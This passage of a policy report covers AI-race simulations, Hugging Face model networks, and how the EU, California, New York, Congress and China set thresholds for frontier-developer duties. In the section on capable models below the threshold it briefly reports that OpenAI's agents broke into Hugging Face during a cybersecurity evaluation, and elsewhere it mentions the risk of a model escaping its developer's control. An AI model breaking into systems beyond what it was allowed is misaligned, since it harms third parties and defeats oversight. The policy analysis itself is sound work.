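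Cimpeanu and colleagues also tested a well-mixed population in which a tenth of the players were fixed as safe, and found "very little effect" on how the rest behaved. They suggest that the fixed players would matter only if success had much less influence on whom players copy.

The early-race payoffs show why. If a tenth of a developer's rivals are safe, it averages about 42 per rival by being unsafe and less than 7 by being safe. The fixed players even make unsafe conduct slightly more profitable, because each is a rival an unsafe developer can beat to the prize. Fixing more players doesn't help either. If eight laboratories all compete with one another and the law holds seven to safe conduct, the eighth earns 529 by being unsafe and 357 by being safe.

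In *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, Cardillo and Masuda (2019) found the same pattern in a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 players, where fixed cooperators barely changed what the others did. But in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice if the other player cooperates too, fixing about 15% of the players as cooperators was enough to convert everyone else. On a scale-free network, fixed cooperators spread cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only once they made up more than a quarter of the population. Cardillo and Masuda placed them at random, so this is weak evidence of how many hubs would be needed.

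It therefore matters whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The early race just barely becomes a stag hunt if developers care about their income over the whole race rather than their average per round. Even then, in a well-mixed population, a developer does better by being safe only when more than 97% of its rivals are safe. A small group could lead the rest to adopt safety only if something made cutting corners much less attractive, such as liability for accidents or customers who insist on precautions.

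Concentrated duties could still work at the frontier. A law that binds all eight laboratories makes all eight safe if they comply, but it does so by changing their conduct directly, not through imitation. The argument then depends on covering every laboratory that matters, including any abroad, and the claim that a few can lead the rest does not justify exempting any of them.

Imitation may matter more outside this group. Thousands of smaller developers each compete with a few specialist rivals and perhaps one or two of the leading laboratories. In that wider network, the leading laboratories could be hubs, with many more links than a typical startup. The hub result therefore more plausibly describes how small firms respond to the leaders than how the leaders respond to one another.

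### What developers copy, and from whom

In the simulations, developers imitate only the rivals they compete with. Real developers also learn from published research, released models, firms in other markets and employees who change jobs. A laboratory can adopt a testing method from a university group or a security practice from a bank, though it competes with neither.

Learning from people outside the competition could help safety spread. In the early race, a safe developer surrounded by unsafe rivals earns too little to attract imitators, but a firm in another market may be prospering with similar precautions, and developers could copy it. Published research can also make precautions cheaper, which changes the payoffs. But methods for building models faster spread the same way. And if developers learn mostly from people they don't compete with, the developer with the most rivals may not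 be the most influential, so a regulator who counted rivals could pick the wrong firms.

Imitators in the model also know more than real ones. A developer compares its income with a rival's, and both figures already include the expected prize and the risk of disaster. Real developers have to choose before anyone has won the prize, and a disaster that hasn't happened doesn't appear in a company's accounts. At most they can see market income, which in the early-race example is:

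| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| UNSAFE | 1.2 | 1.5 |

A developer now does better by choosing the opposite of its rival's move. If developers in a well-mixed population copied whoever had the higher market income, they would settle at about 60% safe, where both strategies earn the same. Requiring a tenth of them to be safe would then change little, because the others would become slightly less careful and the total would stay near 60%. Cardillo and Masuda observed this effect in the hawk–dove game, where the better move is also the opposite of the other player's. When success strongly influenced copying, adding players who always cooperate made the others less cooperative. So the effect of regulating a few developers depends heavily on what the others can observe, even if the underlying race is the same.

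Laboratory experiments with human players give mixed evidence on whether network structure matters. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) found that people responded to their neighbours' actions and not their payoffs, so the network mattered little. In *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, however, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that putting people with a strong sense of fairness at the hubs of a bargaining network made offers fairer.

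### Partial precautions and changing rivals

Simulated developers are always safe or always unsafe, but a real one can test its models thoroughly and protect their weights poorly, or take precautions only while it is ahead. Its rivals can also copy selectively. If a regulated hub publishes a safety plan and spends heavily on testing, competitors may imitate the plan, which is cheap and visible, and skip the testing. The hub would then appear more influential than it is.

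Strategies that respond to a rival can also change which conduct spreads. Fernández Domingos and Han built a two-player model that added two such strategies to the usual pair. Both repeat the rival's last move, but one starts safe and the other starts unsafe. With strong imitation, developers that were always unsafe did best when the maximum risk of losing everything was 10%, those that started unsafe and then followed their rival did best at 60%, and those that started safe and then followed their rival did best at 90%. A cautious hub might therefore win over many rivals in a very dangerous race but few in a less dangerous one. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest, based on the well-mixed results, that in a late race these responsive strategies might offset the harm that players that are always safe do to useful innovation.

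The links in the simulations never change, while real companies enter markets, leave them and merge. Allowing players to change partners often helps cooperation, although Masuda notes that researchers had studied this only where links took little from players' payoffs. It helps partly because a cooperator can drop a partner who exploits it. An AI developer can't drop a reckless rival, because it can't stop that rival from selling to its customers. It can break the link only by leaving the market and giving up its influence there.

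Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that policymakers might make developers' links more unequal to ease the race. Acting on this advice would be risky without knowing whether real developers' payoffs add up across rivals. If they don't, the policy would concentrate the market and bring almost none of the expected safety gain.

### Who the hubs are in the data

The best data on links concern models rather than competing companies. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) used records from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, to trace which models people had built from others. Their network contains 685,139 models and 682,785 links. Most models have few or no descendants and a small minority have very many, a pattern broadly consistent with a scale-free network.

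The network of models on Hugging Face is even more unequal than the networks in the race simulations. Scale-free networks follow a power law, in which the share of members with k links is proportional to k^(−γ), and a smaller γ means more extreme hubs. Cimpeanu and colleagues used networks with γ = 3, while Wei and colleagues estimate γ = 1.92 for the number of models built directly on each Hugging Face model. Members with at least 100 links are about a hundredth as common as those with at least 10 in the simulated networks, but about an eighth as common in the Hugging Face data.

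The largest connected group holds 43.7% of the models, and its widely reused members include Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. BERT and GPT-2 are small models from the 2010s, far behind the frontier. New models rarely displace widely reused ones. Wei and colleagues checked whether developers built on a new model or on its predecessors in the 90 days after its release. On a scale from −1 (only the predecessors) to 1 (only the new model), the average score was −0.53. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on the same site, also found large families with many generations, and one IBM model had 146 descendants.

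Downloads give a different list of leaders. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. To exclude old models that software fetches automatically, they ranked developers by downloads made within a year of a model's creation. Their figures can be set beside the others:

| Measure | Leaders |
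|---|---|
| Models built on a given model (Wei and colleagues) | a few base models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B |
| Downloads, 2020 to 2025 (Longpre and colleagues) | Google 6.5%, Stable Diffusion 5.4%, the account Bingsu 5.3% |
| Downloads of models created from August 2024 to August 2025 (Longpre and colleagues) | LM Studio's community account 16.4%, DeepSeek 9.6%, Comfy 5.4%, Qwen 4.6% |
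| Revenue from open and closed models (an estimate cited by Longpre and colleagues) | developers of closed models, 95% between them |

Leading AI developers can lose their position within a few years, whereas the simulated hubs keep theirs for 10,000 generations. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads before late 2022, but their share was marginal by 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese, had 14% in the most recent year.

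The ranking also depends on whether a download is credited to the developer of the original model or to whoever repackaged it. LM Studio's community account and Comfy mostly repackage other developers' models to run more efficiently. Together with MLX, a similar group, they accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Crediting the original developers instead would reduce these intermediaries' share and increase the original developers' share. A regulator interested in how a model was trained would want to count downloads by original developer, while one interested in the version people run might want to count them by repackager.

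The developers that lead in revenue are yet another group, largely different from those that lead in downloads. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models account for 80% of use and 95% of revenue, and these models don't appear in download counts. OpenAI ranks seventh in downloads since 2020, but largely because of an image-recognition model and a speech-recognition model, not the closed models behind its chatbot. Neither study ranks individual developers by training compute or revenue, so we can't tell from them how many firms would lead on every measure.

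Even a perfect ranking of this kind would not test the race model. A link in the Hugging Face data shows that one model was built from another, and a download shows that somebody obtained a copy. Neither shows that two developers compete, watch each other's profits or imitate each other's precautions. The data suggest that a few models have many dependants, which is a different kind of influence from a hub's. A proper test would need evidence of which developers compete in which markets, who learns from whom, and how precautions spread through these connections.

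No published study appears to have tested the hub result on such data. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, the 2026 review of this field, notes few attempts to quantify what proposed AI regulations would achieve and describes no such test. The closest later work on networks, *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), models AI-assisted attackers and defenders, not developers racing to build AI.

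## How laws choose which developers carry duties, and what they require

The laws and bills described here impose duties based on the computing power behind a model, the company's revenue, its number of users, or whether it serves the public. A company can report these facts about itself, or a regulator can look them up. None of the laws or bills depends on how many competitors a developer has, which is what makes it a hub in the race model. Because the triggers differ from place to place, the same company can face heavy duties in one and almost none in another.

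### The EU's basic level

The EU AI Act imposes basic duties on every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act gives no numerical test for which models are general-purpose, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

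The compute threshold is only a guide. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't covered if it can only transcribe speech, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold is. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will follow the guidelines when it enforces the Act.

A company can be a provider without selling its model if it offers the model as a free download or uses it internally in a way that is essential to a service for others. Boreal, the hypothetical retailer whose model runs its warehouses and answers its customers, would have to comply. A firm that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification is large enough.

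Besides the copyright policy and the training summary, providers at this level must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They must also give information to firms that build on their models. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

Open-source developers are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data behind them. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, according to *AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the Act.

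Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. To qualify, a model's licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute it free of charge. The European Commission rules out licences for research only and licences that require special permission above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 requires such permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Meta would owe the full documentation even though anyone can download the weights. Requiring users to provide personal data also counts as charging for the model, unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure.

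### How a model reaches the EU's upper level

The heavier duties apply to systemic-risk models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as equivalent in capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

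Designation can cover influence that training compute doesn't measure. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. The Act's Annex XIII presumes that a model has a wide reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, which is the closest any of these laws comes to counting the firms that depend on a model. Designation could reach a developer like Dune, the hypothetical laboratory whose free model is built into 9,000 products, although free downloads may leave no register of business users to count.

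The European Commission specifies which computation counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A developer must count pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of its own synthetic training data, including any samples it discards. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a parent model that it distils. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP on distilling a rival's model, which took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Only the 5 × 10^24 FLOP counts, so the new model avoids the duties attached to the threshold unless the Commission designates it or finds that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

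A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute to within 30% before pre-training starts. A company that plans to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has to notify the Commission before the model exists.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, for example by submitting actual or forecast test results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not exempt a model because of safety measures, since in its view a model with mitigations still has risks that someone must manage. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the heavier duties end, but the Commission can still designate the model later. The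 provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The upper level is meant to change as the technology advances. The European Commission says that "high-impact" does not refer to a fixed level of capability, so a model near the frontier today may not count as one of the most advanced in two years. The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. The official text of 27 July 2026 still uses 10^25, but the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

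*Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD, requires providers with the heavier duties to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. These duties apply from the start of pre-training until the model is no longer in use. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice, which most of those affected have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, and can expect more questions.

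### EU enforcement since August 2026

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order safety measures, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €300 million for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €20 million, which is three quarters of its turnover. The Act requires fines to be proportionate.

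The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, delayed other parts of it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives new dates of December 2027 and August 2028 for the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change, but developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

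The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers when these are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their heavier duties.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the EU's first formal step was to send requests for information to more than 30 providers. Most were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission didn't say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them. The requests therefore reached well beyond the handful of firms at the frontier. An incomplete or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.

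On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman for the Commission said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. For the period up to 13 September, Cornelißen lists information requests, an incident report from OpenAI and tests of two leading models by the EU's cybersecurity agency, but no fine or recall. Before ordering a recall, the Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue in which the provider could offer commitments, which the Commission could then make binding.

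The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is about one person for each provider that received a request. Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about scarce technical staff applies here and is a practical reason to keep the upper level small.

### California's two tiers

California's SB 53 also has two tiers, but even the lower one has a much higher compute threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, counts a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers counts the previous year's revenue of all companies under common control, so a high-revenue parent cannot avoid the upper tier by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

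All frontier developers have some duties. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a short transparency report that gives a means of contact, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report such dangers.

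Large frontier developers must also have a frontier AI framework for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it then does, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarize its risk assessments, and it must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. The law doesn't set a required level of safety for models, so each company largely sets its own standard and must then follow it.

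The law's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that fails to report a serious incident breaks the law but isn't subject to that penalty, although its employees can sue over retaliation. Cinder, the hypothetical laboratory with the world's most capable model and revenue of $150 million, would have only the lower tier's duties and would face no civil penalty for violating them. If its revenue rose to $2 billion this year, it would enter the upper tier next January.

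### How California arrived at $500 million

The revenue test came late in the drafting of SB 53. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have applied safety rules to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In early July 2025, SB 53 used only a compute threshold. That month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

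By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis with the same title, lists this among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The Legislature also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Neither analysis bases the threshold on evidence about which companies pose a danger, and the figure seems to reflect a judgement about which ones can bear the cost.

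The July bill had only one tier, so a developer with a powerful model and less than $100 million in revenue would have had no duties as a developer. The final September version gives such a company the lighter duties. It exempts more firms from the demanding rules than the July bill did, but requires basic disclosure from every firm above the compute threshold.

The final law makes coverage harder to change than the July bill would have. The bill would have let the Attorney General redefine a large developer by regulation from 2027, but not to cover firms that had few resources or were well behind the frontier. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and sends recommendations to the Legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change them. The review must consider whether a company can tell before training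 that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour simple numerical thresholds over judgements about influence.

### New York and Illinois follow California

New York's RAISE Act originally applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on compute and banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It also covered distilled models. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced the spending floor and the coverage of distilled models with California's language.

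This changed which developers the law would reach. A startup can raise and spend $200 million on computing power before it earns any revenue. The original New York test would have covered that startup, but a revenue test leaves it out of the upper tier. A company that distils a frontier model with little compute of its own also no longer comes under the act for doing so.

New York kept some differences. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The earlier bill had set the maximum penalties at $10 million and $30 million.

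Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition as California, according to Maldonado. The three states therefore agree closely on who counts as a frontier developer, so companies don't have to work out their status three times. However, any mistake in California's definition now affects all three states.

### Proposals in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would write California's definition into federal law. The same effort produced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a trigger of more than 10^26 operations, with duties that increase with the developer's size. Large frontier developers would publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents, much as in California. The very largest would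 also have to hire independent verification organisations, which the Commerce Department would license.

The bill thus puts its most expensive duty on even fewer firms than SB 53 does, and brings back a form of the outside audit that California dropped. It would also let the Commerce Department adjust the thresholds by rule, a power closer to the European Commission's than to California's yearly recommendations.

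Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The power to block a model would therefore depend on the danger it posed, regardless of the developer's size.

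Critics said the draft compared poorly with the FRONTIER Act because it would require evaluators to register but not to obtain a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic called the wording of that part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

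SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could replace much of what the states have done. If Congress kept the states' 10^26 threshold, the main changes would be to the duties and who enforces them.

### A list of names, and a rule without a size test

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't use thresholds. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to it. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes it in *What's In A Name?* as a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later.

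A list of names makes clear who has signed. It can also include a company like Nvidia, whose influence comes mainly from making the chips that others use for training. But a new laboratory isn't covered until someone invites it and it agrees to sign, and a signatory can leave without breaking the law.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, with no minimum compute or revenue. Providers must use lawful training data, label generated content and keep out prohibited content. Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A company or research institute that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public is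 exempt, however powerful the model is.

A two-person startup with a public chatbot therefore has duties in China, while a large laboratory testing a dangerous model in private has none under these rules. California's SB 53 exempts the startup but requires a large frontier developer to assess the risks of using its models internally. Much of this difference comes from what each government fears. China's measures are largely about what the public sees and reads, and California's are about rare disasters that the most powerful models might cause.

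### The designs compared

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic level | general-purpose model on the EU market; 10^23 FLOP as a guide | documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, upper level | capabilities matching the frontier, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | the basic duties plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | the same |
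| California SB 53, lower tier | a model above 10^26 operations | basic transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | no civil penalty; employees can sue over retaliation |
| California SB 53, upper tier | the same, plus group revenue above $500 million | the lower-tier duties plus a published framework and risk summaries | up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | California's definitions | safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | up to $1 million, then $3 million |
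| FRONTIER Act (bill) | a model above 10^26 operations, with tiers by developer size | framework and incident reports; licensed verifiers for the very largest | not yet law |
| White House accord | six named companies | internal safety teams, outside auditors | none; voluntary |
| China's interim measures | generative AI service open to the public in mainland China | lawful data, labels, content controls; security assessment for some | warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

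### Five developers put to the test

Applying the EU and Californian rules to one well-documented model from each of five developers shows how the rules work. All five models date from before August 2025, so the results don't show each company's full position today.

Few developers publish their training compute. Where they publish a model's size and the amount of training text, a common approximation is

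training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a short piece of text and the parameters are those active for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest of EleutherAI's Pythia models has 12 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

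Meta published its compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The figures for Grok 3 and Mistral Large 2 are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group. Maldonado cites Epoch's finding that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26.

| Developer and model | Training compute | Annual revenue, with affiliates | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
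|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 3 | above 10^26 (estimate) | above $500 million (estimate) | upper level | upper tier |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 (published) | above $160 billion (published) | upper level | not covered |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 2 | about 2 × 10^25 (estimate) | below $500 million (estimate) | upper level, unless rebutted | not covered |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 | about 3.3 × 10^24 (estimate) | not published | basic level, unless designated | not covered |
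| EleutherAI, Pythia 12B | about 2.2 × 10^22 (estimate) | far below $500 million (estimate) | probably not covered | not covered |

Judged by these models, the EU's upper level includes three of the five developers and California's upper tier includes only xAI. The whole difference comes from California's compute threshold of 10^26, which is ten times the EU's. Meta and Mistral fall below it, so they aren't even in California's lower tier, and California considers revenue only for developers above it. xAI's place in the upper tier doesn't depend on its own sales, because the affiliate rule adds those of the social network X, which xAI bought in 2025, and of SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026.

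SB 53 classifies developers, so training a single model above 10^26 operations would move Meta into the upper tier. The EU classifies each model separately, and one provider can have models at different levels. Mistral could submit evidence that its model is well behind the frontier and ask the Commission to lift the heavier duties. California has no such procedure, so a developer above its threshold stays covered however weak its model turns out to be.

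California's bill does not cover DeepSeek's R1, even though the September analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives R1 as an example of a frontier model, alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. DeepSeek built R1 by training its V3 model further, and that additional training would have had to use nearly 30 times as much compute as V3 itself to reach California's threshold. In the EU, the Commission could designate such a model if it judged the model's capabilities or reach to be great enough.

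## How well compute and revenue identify the developers that matter

California defines its upper tier by training compute, a proxy for how capable a developer's models are, and revenue, a proxy for whether the developer can afford to comply. Both measures misclassify some developers, and the errors grow as training methods improve.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power a model will take, because it has to budget for it. Bommasani and colleagues stress the value of knowing this early. Test results exist only after training and usage figures only after release, which is too late for a duty about how to train the model. They also ask whether anyone besides the developer can check the measurement. They warn that a law may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it applies to them, as an earlier AI rule in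 New York suggests.

| Measurement | When the developer knows it | Who else can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | roughly, before training | whoever runs or monitors the data centre |
| Revenue | at the end of the year | auditors and tax authorities |
| Spending on AI research | planned in advance, exact at the end of the year | auditors, if they can separate it from other spending |
| Test results | after training | outside evaluators with access to the model |
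| Users and dependent products | after release | often nobody, if the model is open-weight |

Compute has also tracked capability. Researchers found "scaling laws", under which a model's errors in predicting text shrink predictably as compute and data grow. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that regulators could therefore follow scarce chips and electricity to the few companies attempting very large training runs, and estimate how large an advance each run would roughly bring. Toner and Fist noted in CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* that the largest training runs in 2023 already cost at least tens of millions of dollars, more than small developers could afford.

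None of this is a reason to choose 10^26 in particular. According to Maldonado, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced that threshold when no model on the market had reached it. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research finding that models above it are especially likely to be dangerous. Supporters of SB 1047, the earlier California bill that was vetoed, mostly meant it as a rough marker for the generation of models after GPT-4.

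Bullock and colleagues (2024) explain in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a compute threshold can fail to track risk at either step. The 2023 order reflected this problem by setting a second threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, since the same amount of compute can be much more worrying in one field than in another.

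### How many models are above 10^26

Grok 3 crossed California's compute threshold in February 2025, though some explainers still say no model has. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates how many more will follow. It projects that the compute used in the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year, spreads other models below that maximum in the historical pattern, and counts those above the threshold.

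| Epoch AI's scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | investment levels off and few developers keep up |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | past trends continue |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | investment booms and spreads to many developers |

These figures cover only "notable" models, such as highly cited or widely used ones. A model and its later variants, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, count as one model.

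Two developments make the lower projections for the start of 2027, now weeks away, more plausible. The median scenario assumed that the number of notable models released each year would rise by 18%. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a fall in every major region in 2025, with 50 releases in the United States and 30 in China, though late additions may raise those figures. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

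An exact count would need data that the laboratories mostly keep private. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that the laboratories know these numbers and could publish them at once. Until they do, outsiders must estimate them, sometimes from a model's test scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute was public, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

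The number of developers above the compute thresholds grows more slowly than the number of models, which critics usually cite when they say the thresholds will soon cover too much. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of them. Under SB 53, a company with ten frontier models needs only one safety framework. The EU classifies each model separately, so the number of models matters more there. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. With the 36 staff it had when enforcement began, the Commission's evaluation unit would then have about three to nine models per person.

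Those 12 developers also include some surprising ones, such as Aramco, the Saudi oil company, whose model is just above the EU's threshold at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A large firm from another industry can easily afford that much compute without being near the frontier.

### Capable models below the threshold

The opposite error, missing a developer that matters, is harder to see because nobody has to report a model that falls below the threshold. The best evidence comes from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his disclosure that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and some were well below 10^26. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. According to the LessWrong user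 backslashN, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the compute totals include the later stages of training.

Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer under SB 53, since one model above 10^26 operations is enough to qualify. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models being above that threshold. But the law requires a transparency report only before the release of a new frontier model, so a highly capable Claude model below the threshold wouldn't need one.

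McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site during a cybersecurity evaluation. But he acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so only OpenAI could confirm how much compute it used to train the models involved.

Efficiency gains would produce this result even if nobody were trying to avoid the law. Suppose that a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and that the compute needed for it falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it takes 10^26 / r^t, and it reaches 10^25 when

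t = 1 / log₁₀(r).

If r is 3, the answer is about 2.1 years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that r was close to 3 from 2012 to 2023, with a range from just under 2 to just over 5.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years for a capability to go from 10^26 to 10^25 | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
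| 3-fold | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.4 | 6.7 × 10^23 |
| 9-fold | 1.0 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

Training Grok 3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At the threefold rate, another developer could have matched it with less than 10^26 FLOP by about July 2026, and could do so with less than 10^25 by about August 2028.

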